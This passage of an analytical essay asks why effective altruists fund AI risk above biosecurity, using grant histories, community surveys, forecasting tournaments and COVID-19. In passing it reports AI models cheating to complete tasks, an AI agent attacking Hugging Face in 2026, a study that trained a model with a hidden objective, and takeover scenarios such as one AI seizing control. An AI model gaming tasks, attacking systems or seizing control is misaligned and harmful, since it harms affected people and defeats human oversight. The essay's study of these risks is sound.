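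### What happened to biosecurity

Open Philanthropy kept funding biosecurity, as we would expect if Karnofsky changed his mind because of what he learned about AI, since none of his reasons implied that pandemics were less dangerous. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky (2016) hoped to recommend at least $10 million of biosecurity grants in the next year, but set no such target for AI. In October 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $2.7 million to a programme that trains future leaders in biosecurity.

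Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes a much larger grant of $16 million over three years, made in January 2017. It was Open Philanthropy's largest grant in the field at the time, and it went to what the funder considered the leading American think tank on pandemic preparedness. The centre depended heavily on government contracts, which took up its leaders' time and limited what it could recommend. The grant was expected to raise the centre's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. Only about a third of its work would be on global catastrophic risks, because the centre gave them lower priority than Open Philanthropy did. Jaime Yassif, the biosecurity specialist, thought highly of the centre, and Open Philanthropy reasoned that the systems for stopping ordinary epidemics would also help against the worst ones.

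According to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, AI received about $40 million in 2017 and biosecurity about $15 million. But $30 million of the AI money was the grant to OpenAI, and without it biosecurity would have received more than AI. The $15 million also seems to leave out the Johns Hopkins grant, since three other grants account for about $12 million of it. In September 2019, Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins centre another $20.2 million.

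These grants show that the funder didn't lose interest in pandemics once its leaders had friends in AI, which rules out a crude version of the social explanation. A milder version is still possible because biosecurity was also popular in the community that Karnofsky had come to trust, so someone who had simply absorbed that community's opinions would have funded both causes.

Staff time is a better test of Open Philanthropy's priorities than money, because money was not scarce. Its *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reports that total grants rose from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016, so the organisation could fund AI without cutting biosecurity's budget. But it had few senior staff. It gave AI a full-time specialist and a large share of Karnofsky's and Beckstead's time, and left biosecurity mainly to Yassif.

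Open Philanthropy had a practical reason for this arrangement, since AI safety was so new that the organisation's leaders had to work out for themselves what to fund. But it also meant that the person with the most influence over priorities spent 2016 learning about AI first-hand. His account of how his views changed doesn't describe learning about biosecurity in the same way. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its plan for that year that putting two generalists on AI would reduce its capacity to compare causes. It would therefore have been less likely to notice if it had ranked AI too far above other causes.

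## Who ranks AI above pandemics, inside the movement and outside it

Karnofsky and a few colleagues could decide what Open Philanthropy funded, but not what thousands of other effective altruists believed. The best evidence of those beliefs is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs. Respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority, and can give several causes the same rating. About 1,850 people rated causes in 2024. Ballan summarises the results in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, and the table shows the four highest-rated causes.

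| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |

More than twice as many members give AI the top rating as give it to biosecurity, but the gap is much smaller when near-top ratings are included. Most members think biosecurity is very important, but few think it is the most important cause.

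Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey*, describe a smaller survey from the winter of 2023–24 in which about 600 people said how they would divide the movement's resources, which ratings don't directly show. On average, respondents gave 23.2% to AI and 16.0% to all other existential risks together. To match Coefficient Giving's 2024 ratio of 5.6 to one between AI and biosecurity, they would have had to give biosecurity only about a quarter of that 16.0%. They would probably have given it more, because members rate biosecurity above nuclear war and the remaining existential risks. Members therefore seem to agree with the funder's order but to want a smaller gap. A group of the movement's leaders who answered a similar question in 2019 wanted to give more to AI and other existential risks than these members did.

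AI's average rating has risen steadily since the survey first included it in 2015. Most other causes reached their highest ratings in 2020. Biosecurity seems to have peaked later. Elsey and Moss found that its rating rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, and it had fallen by 2024. COVID-19 may have contributed to the rise, but AI and several other causes also gained support in that period. In 2020, the share of members who put biosecurity at the top grew by only two percentage points. They were not necessarily ignoring evidence, because a natural pandemic reveals little about whether somebody will engineer a much worse one.

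### What goes with a high rating for AI

Members who describe themselves as highly engaged rate AI higher than less engaged members do, but the two groups rate biosecurity about the same. Whatever separates the groups seems to favour AI in particular, as the sociological explanations require. If involvement made people worry more about extinction in general, both ratings should rise. But people who defend prioritising AI would expect the same pattern if the case for AI takes longer to understand than the case for pandemics, which someone who has just lived through COVID-19 can see without joining a movement.

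In both 2022 and 2024, members also tended to rate AI higher if they thought the long-term future was the most important consideration, were comfortable with projects that had a low chance of success but a high potential impact, or expected most of the future's value to come from digital minds. These beliefs had little connection with support for biosecurity. That is surprising for longtermism, which is a reason to prevent human extinction from any cause, though some longtermists may doubt that a pandemic could cause it.

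Biosecurity may also attract many people who aren't longtermists. Rethink Charity, which ran the 2019 survey, also asked respondents to choose a single broad cause. Among those who had called AI a top priority, 85% chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks, compared with 55% of those who had called biosecurity a top priority.

In 2024, people who rated AI highly were more likely to reject the idea that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. Critics could attribute this to the rationalist community's contrarian outlook. It could also be a sensible reaction to the years when Karnofsky and others found that most experts hadn't examined the question.

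Rethink Priorities' earlier *EA Survey 2018* tested the rationalist connection more directly. It found that LessWrong members were more likely than others to make AI their top cause, and that members of both LessWrong and the EA Forum were more likely still. People who had become involved through 80,000 Hours or a personal contact leaned towards AI, while those who came through Giving What We Can leaned towards global poverty.

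In 2019, the odds that a LessWrong member gave AI top priority were 2.5 times those of a non-member, after Rethink Charity adjusted for other characteristics. For example, if 20% of non-members gave AI top priority, about 38% of otherwise similar LessWrong members would. The odds ratio for people who had joined through 80,000 Hours was 1.9. However, the models behind these figures explained only 2–11% of the variation in ratings, so most of the disagreement among members had other causes. Some people may also have joined LessWrong because they already worried about AI.

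These results support the claim that rationalists brought an unusual interest in AI into the movement, but they don't explain why AI kept rising. In 2014, 39% of survey respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, but by 2024 the share was below 10%. Over the same decade, the share who had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours grew from 3–5% to about 16%. If recruitment from LessWrong had sustained the priority given to AI, that priority should have weakened as LessWrong's share fell. The rationalists' influence could have continued indirectly through institutions like 80,000 Hours, but by then those institutions had their own reasons for ranking AI first.

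Dylan Matthews's suspicion that AI appealed to the kind of men who filled the movement also has some support. In 2018, 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women chose AI as the top cause. But by 2024, engagement predicted members' priorities much better than gender or other demographic characteristics did.

### Persuasion, company and departure

More engaged members may favour AI because they have learned more, because they defer to friends, or because people who care less about AI leave. Departures alone can have a large effect. Suppose 30 of 100 new members put AI first. If 80% of those 30 stay and become engaged, but only 40% of the other 70 do, the engaged group will contain 24 people who put AI first and 28 who don't. The share who put AI first will have risen from 30% to 46%.

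Departures can't be the whole explanation, because many members have changed their minds. In 2019, 42% of survey respondents said they prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they first got involved. Most of them had switched from global poverty, and most now favoured the long-term future. But only people who were still involved enough to answer could report a switch. Differing cause preferences were the second most common reason people gave for their declining interest in effective altruism, so some departures probably made the movement more uniform.

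Learning is harder to separate from social influence. In 2024, 61% of highly engaged respondents said personal contact with effective altruists had been important for getting involved, compared with 27% of less engaged respondents. But such contact could expose people to good arguments as easily as to social pressure. In the 2020 survey, support for longtermist causes as a group depended more on how engaged people were than on how long they had been involved. That counts slightly against the idea that members come to understand these causes over the years, although an engaged newcomer might read all the main arguments in a few months.

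Rethink Charity noted in 2019 that it lacked panel data, meaning repeated answers from the same people. Such data could separate these explanations. If arguments persuade members, their ratings of AI should rise after they study the case, even when their friends favour other causes, and should stay high after they leave. If friends matter more, ratings should follow the views of a member's local group and drift back when that member moves away. If departures explain the gap, each person's rating should stay about the same, but people who rated AI low in their first survey should disappear from later ones. Panel data could also show whether members who study pandemics as closely come to rate biosecurity higher.

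### The 2022 tournament

People outside the movement had less reason to share its priorities. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

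Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to pay a prize for it, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. The table gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

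| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| All pathogens, engineered and natural | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |

The superforecasters considered AI about 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, but less than three times as likely to cause a catastrophe. When natural pandemics are included, their catastrophe forecasts for AI and disease are nearly equal. Ranking AI far above pandemics on the basis of these forecasts therefore depends on caring specifically about extinction.

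The specialists thought both dangers were greater. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the AI experts' medians as 12% for a catastrophe and 3% for extinction. Seven biological risk experts put extinction from all pathogens at about 1%. The three-to-one ratio between the specialists' extinction estimates for AI and pathogens is close to Ord's, though his estimates cover more than extinction. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, every group of participants thought biological threats were less likely than either AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

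Effective altruists who cite this agreement should also acknowledge where outsiders disagree with them. The outsiders who rank AI above pandemics also rank nuclear weapons above pandemics, whereas 80,000 Hours ranks engineered pandemics above nuclear war. The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe.

Tournament participants spent months discussing AI, but the organisers feared that a debate about how a pathogen might kill everyone could produce dangerous information, so they asked about the worst pandemics only in separate surveys before and after the tournament. Participants gave no written reasons in those surveys, and the superforecasters therefore had little chance to hear the strongest case for fearing engineered pathogens. Secrecy could have made them underestimate biological risk relative to AI, as it could have inside the movement.

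### How far the forecasters were outsiders

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some experts through the EA Forum and organisations that study existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quotes under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts' agreement with the movement is therefore weaker evidence than the superforecasters' agreement.

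The biological experts are a particularly weak sample. Only 14 took part, eight of them graduate students, and half had dropped out by the final survey. The organisers thought the experts were probably more worried about catastrophes than people at an ordinary health security conference. More typical biological experts might have put pandemics even further below AI, though more typical AI researchers might have lowered the figure for AI too.

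In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the superforecasters absorbed little of the movement's views from the experts on their teams. After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were, as we might expect if they mostly discuss the subject with people who agree with them.

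### Forecasts since 2022

Participants in the tournament stopped updating their AI forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of those forecasts can now be checked against events. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%.

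Their underestimate of AI progress probably lowered their figures for AI risk. Among the superforecasters who also answered a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. In the survey, their median was 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. But being wrong about AI progress doesn't show that they were wrong about what advanced AI would do. Across all 38 questions that could be checked by then, participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought the next century would be.

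Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI in biology laboratories. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, and the others only the internet. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Virologists overestimated the novices' success the most. After learning the results, 26 respondents lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, while nine raised theirs.

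This is some evidence against a sudden rise in biological risk, but only for novices using the models of that time. In an earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters estimated how more capable models might affect the risk. The median specialist put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same research, reports that the forecasts fell back close to their starting level if DNA orders had to be screened and the models had safeguards. If the specialists are right, known measures could prevent most of the added danger, which strengthens the argument that biosecurity is unusually tractable.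 These figures can't be compared with the tournament's forecasts for AI, because the tournament dealt with far larger catastrophes.

The newest comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by a panel of AI experts that the institute surveys repeatedly. It defines catastrophe as the tournament did. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. If AI remains only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 2% and AI's share at about 30%.

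The institute didn't publish a separate figure for pandemics. In the fast scenario, all dangers unrelated to AI together make up the remaining third, so the typical expert presumably ranks AI above pandemics. In the slow scenario, they make up about 70% of the total, so pandemics could rank above or below AI. As at 80,000 Hours, the ranking depends heavily on how quickly people expect AI to improve.

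### AI researchers and the extinction statement

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the rationalist community, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. When the question mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. Few of the respondents were effective altruists, so the results show that concern about AI had spread well beyond the movement. But Grace and colleagues didn't ask about pandemics, so the results don't show which danger respondents thought was greater.

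The best-known public endorsement doesn't rank the two risks either. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Someone who thought pandemics were the greater danger could consistently have signed it.

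Hinton and Bengio had made their careers in AI long before effective altruism existed, so the movement's social life can't easily explain their concern. The Center for AI Safety, AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute are less clearly independent, because Open Philanthropy has funded all three. The funding doesn't mean Open Philanthropy influenced the answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the superforecasters' low estimates prominently. But a funder that already worried about AI helped decide which questions researchers would put to outsiders, and researchers have asked outsiders far more questions about AI than about pandemics.

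### The order of the risks and their size

Outsiders agree with effective altruists much more on the ranking of the two risks than on their size. In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from pathogens, the specialists' median was more than 80 times the superforecasters'.

Later attempts to reach agreement about the size of AI risk have also failed. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for the events by 2030 that would most change their minds. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Even the sceptics' figure is higher than the tournament superforecasters' 0.01% for extinction from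 engineered pathogens, though the two groups were answering different questions.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on the answer format. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered with odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered with percentages. Superforecasters would probably be less affected because they are more used to thinking about probabilities, but nobody had tested this when the institute announced the results. A format that lowers the estimates for both risks could leave their order unchanged while making the figures nearly meaningless.

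Agreement that AI ranks first therefore supports that ranking much better than it supports any particular budget. The earlier simplified calculation uses Coefficient Giving's 2024 spending ratio and assumes equal tractability. With the superforecasters' figures for extinction, the next AI dollar would be worth almost seven times as much as the next biosecurity dollar. With their figures for catastrophe, or the specialists' figures for extinction, it would be worth only about half as much as the next biosecurity dollar.

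When the organisers asked participants how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. In the final survey, superforecasters favoured nuclear risk only when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the time. They answered in 2022, before the largest increases in AI safety funding, so they might not give the next $10,000 to AI today.

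## Whether the early concern about AI was borne out

Dylan Matthews warned in a 2015 article that AI was taking over effective altruism. In April 2026 he took back much of what he had written, and he now calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He discloses that he works for Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder of AI safety, which gives him a reason to speak well of the people he once criticised. He doesn't say whether he changed his mind before or after taking the job. But most of his evidence is public, so readers can check it themselves.

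He blames two habits of thought. One was trust in mainstream institutions. He had reasoned that if AI were about to transform the world, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He saw neither, so he assumed that the small group of worried people were wrong. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or have less reason to try. Karnofsky had made a similar change about ten years earlier, when he stopped treating experts' silence as strong evidence.

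The other habit was disliking anything that sounded like futurism. Matthews could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but an AI that could outsmart people took too much imagination. In 2015 nobody had yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the case for powerful AI had to rest on extrapolation and abstract reasoning. He still thinks such reasoning often fails, but says it worked "shockingly well" this time.

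Matthews concedes only that he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously. He doesn't fault himself for not sharing the AI group's exact view of the danger or of where AI ranks among causes, since its members disagreed about both. He never compares AI with biosecurity, and he doesn't withdraw his old suspicion about why AI appealed to programmers. His examples are also favourable. He names three people he met at the 2015 conference who went on to do influential work, but someone who made the same bet and achieved little would be harder to remember.

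### What a good forecast supports

People who worried early about AI could have been right that it would advance quickly, that it would be dangerous, that work on it would reduce the danger, or that it deserves more resources than biosecurity. Evidence for any one of these claims is at best weak evidence for the others.

The evidence for rapid progress is very strong. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists, who had closer ties to effective altruism, did better than the superforecasters. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, even the specialists gave the AI results that occurred an average chance of only 24.6%. Some people in the movement's circles did better still. In August 2021, before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a long forecast of what AI would be like in 2026. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) calls his predictions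 "frighteningly accurate". Matthews cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of $520 billion in AI infrastructure spending for 2026, which seemed extravagant. By April, companies were on course to spend $650–700 billion.

The same circles also produced some bad forecasts. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had worked at Bostrom's institute, collected several by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI beyond human level, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel admits that he picked the worst examples and that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first, but the dates were still badly wrong.

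More recent forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also been unstable. Wiblin (2026) describes how expectations of very early AGI spread in early 2025, then reversed so much that by the end of the year many people expected it later than they had before. The record is therefore good evidence that AI would improve fast and matter a great deal, but much weaker evidence for any particular forecast of when AGI will arrive.

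The evidence on danger is mixed. AI models sometimes cheat to complete a task, which is a mild form of the behaviour that early writers feared. They can also do real damage. In 2026 an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. henryaj recounts in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but were blocked by safeguards that couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff had to use a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had underestimated AI's cybersecurity abilities, with the median forecast for one test 20 percentage points too low.

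These incidents make it harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction, but no AI system has caused a disaster close to the scale of COVID-19 or taken power from humanity. Matthews says he now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI "much, much more". The tournament gives little reason to extend that trust to their estimates of extinction risk, because participants' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to how worried they were.

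### Whether the work helped

Readers of Matthews's essay argued mostly about whether safety work had achieved anything. One admitted to having been as wrong as Matthews about AI progress, but doubted that AI safety researchers had changed its course. This reader couldn't name a breakthrough MIRI had made in its 25 years, and argued that companies would have studied how their models work anyway, because customers don't want a product nobody understands. The reader also suggested that public worry about AI might come more from *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than from effective altruists.

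Other readers gave examples of progress. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's workings and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to it failed. The sceptic thought the test was artificial and compared it to killing cancer cells in a dish. Another reader listed what the movement had helped to build, including government safety institutes, independent testing organisations and training programmes, often staffed by people who had accepted lower pay. A third pointed out that these are only steps towards making AI safer, and that listing them doesn't answer someone who doubts they will achieve that.

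Supporters' best reply was that AI has not yet been powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so nobody could have prevented one. That is fair, but it also means that they can't yet show that their work prevents catastrophes. Biosecurity has the same difficulty with engineered pandemics, though respirators and better ventilation can at least be shown to work against ordinary diseases.

henryaj raises the possibility that being right made things worse. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Effective altruists also helped work out how predictably language models improve with more computing power, which made it less risky for investors to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. henryaj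 compares this with virologists who were right that viruses are dangerous and may then have caused a pandemic by experimenting on them. The essay concedes that all this might have happened without effective altruists. If it wouldn't have, then their early concern about AI was correct partly because they acted on it.

### COVID-19 as a test

Effective altruists were warning about pandemics years before COVID-19, which may have killed more than 25 million people. It came almost three years before ChatGPT made warnings about AI seem plausible to most people. A critic can say that if effective altruists simply followed the evidence, biosecurity should have pulled ahead in 2020. Members' ratings of it did rise for a while, but it never took a lasting lead, and the funding gap later widened in AI's favour. Effective altruists seem to have given less weight to their correct warning about pandemics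 than to their correct warning about AI. Of the evidence for a sociological explanation, this is probably the hardest for defenders to answer.

Their first answer is that COVID-19 was the wrong kind of disaster. Toby Ord told Axios in March 2020 that it was not a plausible existential threat (*What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, 2020). People who rank causes by the risk of extinction mostly fear engineered pathogens. A natural pandemic is little evidence about those, because the world was going to have a bad pandemic sooner or later, whether the chance of an engineered one that kills everyone was 3% or 0.03%.

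This answer is incomplete because people disagree about whether COVID-19 was natural. In *The Precipice Revisited*, an update written about four years after his book, Ord describes credible investigations as about evenly split between a natural origin and a laboratory accident. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that man-made pandemics are a serious threat, and that a laboratory accident on this scale would be twice as likely if they are. Proof of an accident would raise the estimate to 67%. With the two origins equally likely, it should rise to about 58%, which is a modest change but more than the answer allows.

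Critics can also object that defenders use a double standard. AI rose in the movement's priorities because it became more capable, although it hadn't killed anyone, while defenders say COVID-19, which killed millions, proved little because some people would always have survived. Defenders can reasonably reply that the case for AI risk depended on a disputed prediction that very capable AI would arrive soon, and rapid progress directly supported that prediction. Nobody had seriously disputed that pandemics happen. The equivalent evidence for biosecurity would be a sudden advance in what an attacker could do with a pathogen, and COVID-19 wasn't one.

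Defenders' other answer is that biosecurity seemed likely to become less neglected after COVID-19. Biosecurity specialists expected governments to panic and spend heavily, as they often do after a crisis, before losing interest. A philanthropist who expected the same would have had good reason to put the next dollar elsewhere. Ord recalls that the specialists planned to protect this government money from later cuts and make sure it covered many kinds of pandemic, not just a repeat of COVID-19. But the panic never came, and he calls spending on defences against future pandemics disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States.

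So this answer can excuse a funder for holding back in 2020, but not after it became clear that governments weren't going to pay. By then the pandemic had also made biosecurity look more tractable. Experts had expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but scientists produced several within a year. The pandemic also showed how much disease spreads through the air, which strengthened the case for better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Both would work against pathogens nobody has identified yet, and research on them doesn't help attackers. Faster vaccines may also have lowered the risk, which is a reason to spend less. But on balance, a funder who weighs neglectedness and tractability should have been keener on biosecurity after the pandemic than before it.

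Coefficient Giving later increased its biosecurity grants substantially, but one reason funders gave was that AI might help people make biological weapons. Concern about AI seems to have increased biosecurity funding more than the worst pandemic in a century did, which is roughly what the sociological explanation would predict. Defenders of the turn toward AI would also expect this if they think AI has made engineered pandemics much more likely.

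### The arguments changed but the conclusion stayed

A different reason to suspect motivated reasoning came from inside the movement, before AI's recent successes. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) warned his audience to watch for "justification drift", in which the community stays equally interested in AI while its reasons for the interest keep changing. He named social pressures that might be influencing the community. AI was fun to talk about, it was a pleasingly contrarian answer to the question of what matters most, and few sceptical experts took the time to write detailed criticisms that could correct the community's mistakes.

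A year later, *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) described such a change. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had relied on a sudden jump in ability that would leave one AI system far ahead of everything else. The jump explained how a single system could overpower the world, why people would get no chance to learn from smaller failures, and how a system might behave well until it was too strong to stop. By 2019, several people were giving reasons to worry about AI that didn't depend on such a jump.

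| Danger | Needs a sudden jump? | Would it be an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI leaps ahead and seizes control | Yes | Probably |
| Many AIs with the wrong goals gradually come to run the economy | No | Unclear |
| People misuse AI | No | Rarely |
| AI makes war between great powers more likely | No | Rarely |
| Competition between AI users wears away human values | No | Rarely |

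A machine that seizes control for its own purposes is a danger specific to AI, but people can misuse or fight over any powerful technology. One reader of Adamczewski noted that the arguments about misuse, war and competition didn't explain why AI should be singled out. Someone who put AI first for these reasons would have needed a further argument for putting it above biotechnology.

When people's arguments change, it doesn't always mean they decided on the conclusion first. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Richard Ngo counted at least six distinct arguments for AI safety and thought their number was weak evidence against their quality. But he also repeated Beth Barnes's comparison with nuclear weapons. Campaigners in the 1930s, before any had been built, could have feared deliberate use, an accident, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability.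 They could have disagreed about all of these and still have been right to worry.

Part of the change may also have come from newcomers with different views, and from people only later publishing the newer views they had always held. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a 2020 online discussion, Garfinkel thought average views had shifted over the previous three years. One participant replied that few of the people they knew had changed their minds, and suggested that newcomers trained in machine learning had altered the mix of views. Another pointed out that several of the researchers named as examples had come from other subjects and chosen machine learning because they thought it was the better approach.

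Garfinkel thought that "something went wrong, epistemically", though he wasn't sure what. He argued that new evidence couldn't fully explain the shift, because people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress more than a decade earlier, and some did. Either the community had been too confident before or it was making a mistake now. But he thought it might still have set roughly the right priorities, because almost nobody had been working on AI risk in 2017. In his 2018 talk, he said that probably fewer than a hundred people were working on AI's very long-term effects.

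Confidence that didn't fall when an old argument weakened would be a better sign of motivated reasoning than new arguments are. Suppose someone thinks a sudden jump has a 50% chance of happening, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% with a jump and 5% without one. Their overall estimate is 17.5%, about five times Ord's figure for engineered pandemics. If they then cut the chance of a jump to 10%, their estimate should fall to 7.5%. AI would still rank first, but at only a little over twice Ord's figure. To keep the original estimate, they would need a new reason to think gradual progress is more dangerous than they had believed.

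Garfinkel's recollection suggests that the community was partly willing to revise its views. He remembered people becoming less gloomy between 2017 and 2020, less confident in very early AGI, and more interested in spreading their efforts across several longtermist causes. Yet careers and money kept moving towards AI. In Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he said that many of the newer arguments came down to a few recent blog posts, and that he wouldn't feel comfortable urging people to commit millions of dollars based on those alone, though he still supported expanding the field.

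The arguments have since become more substantial. Carlsmith's six-step version doesn't require a sudden jump, and philosophers now discuss it in academic journals. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, reviews arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. This work answers much of Garfinkel's complaint that nobody had worked out the newer case in detail, although critics such as Thorstad still find that case weak.

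The technology has also changed. Ord wrote that the scenario he had taken from Yudkowsky and Bostrom didn't directly apply to language models, which aren't agents by nature. He expected people to turn them into agents, and people have. A commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's restatement of the case for AI risk, argued that if AI systems about as capable as people exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, their presence greatly complicates the argument that the superhuman ones would take over.

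Longtermists' reasons for worrying about AI are still changing. They now talk more about the danger that a few people will use AI to seize permanent power, which could happen without human extinction. When one longtermist asked colleagues why, some gave good reasons, such as the discovery that AI models understand human intentions better than many had feared. The same person also suspected other causes, including a wish to find common ground with people who care about democracy but not about the distant future. In a survey of 16 people at a recent meeting on existential security, such power grabs ranked first and biological risk fifth, behind four problems connected with AI. The organiser warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

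Some newer arguments for AI risk are also arguments for biosecurity. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would give people, including easier access to other dangerous technologies, whether or not any machine escapes control. If those technologies include engineered pathogens, someone who accepts his argument has a reason to prepare for pandemics even if every AI does exactly what its users ask.
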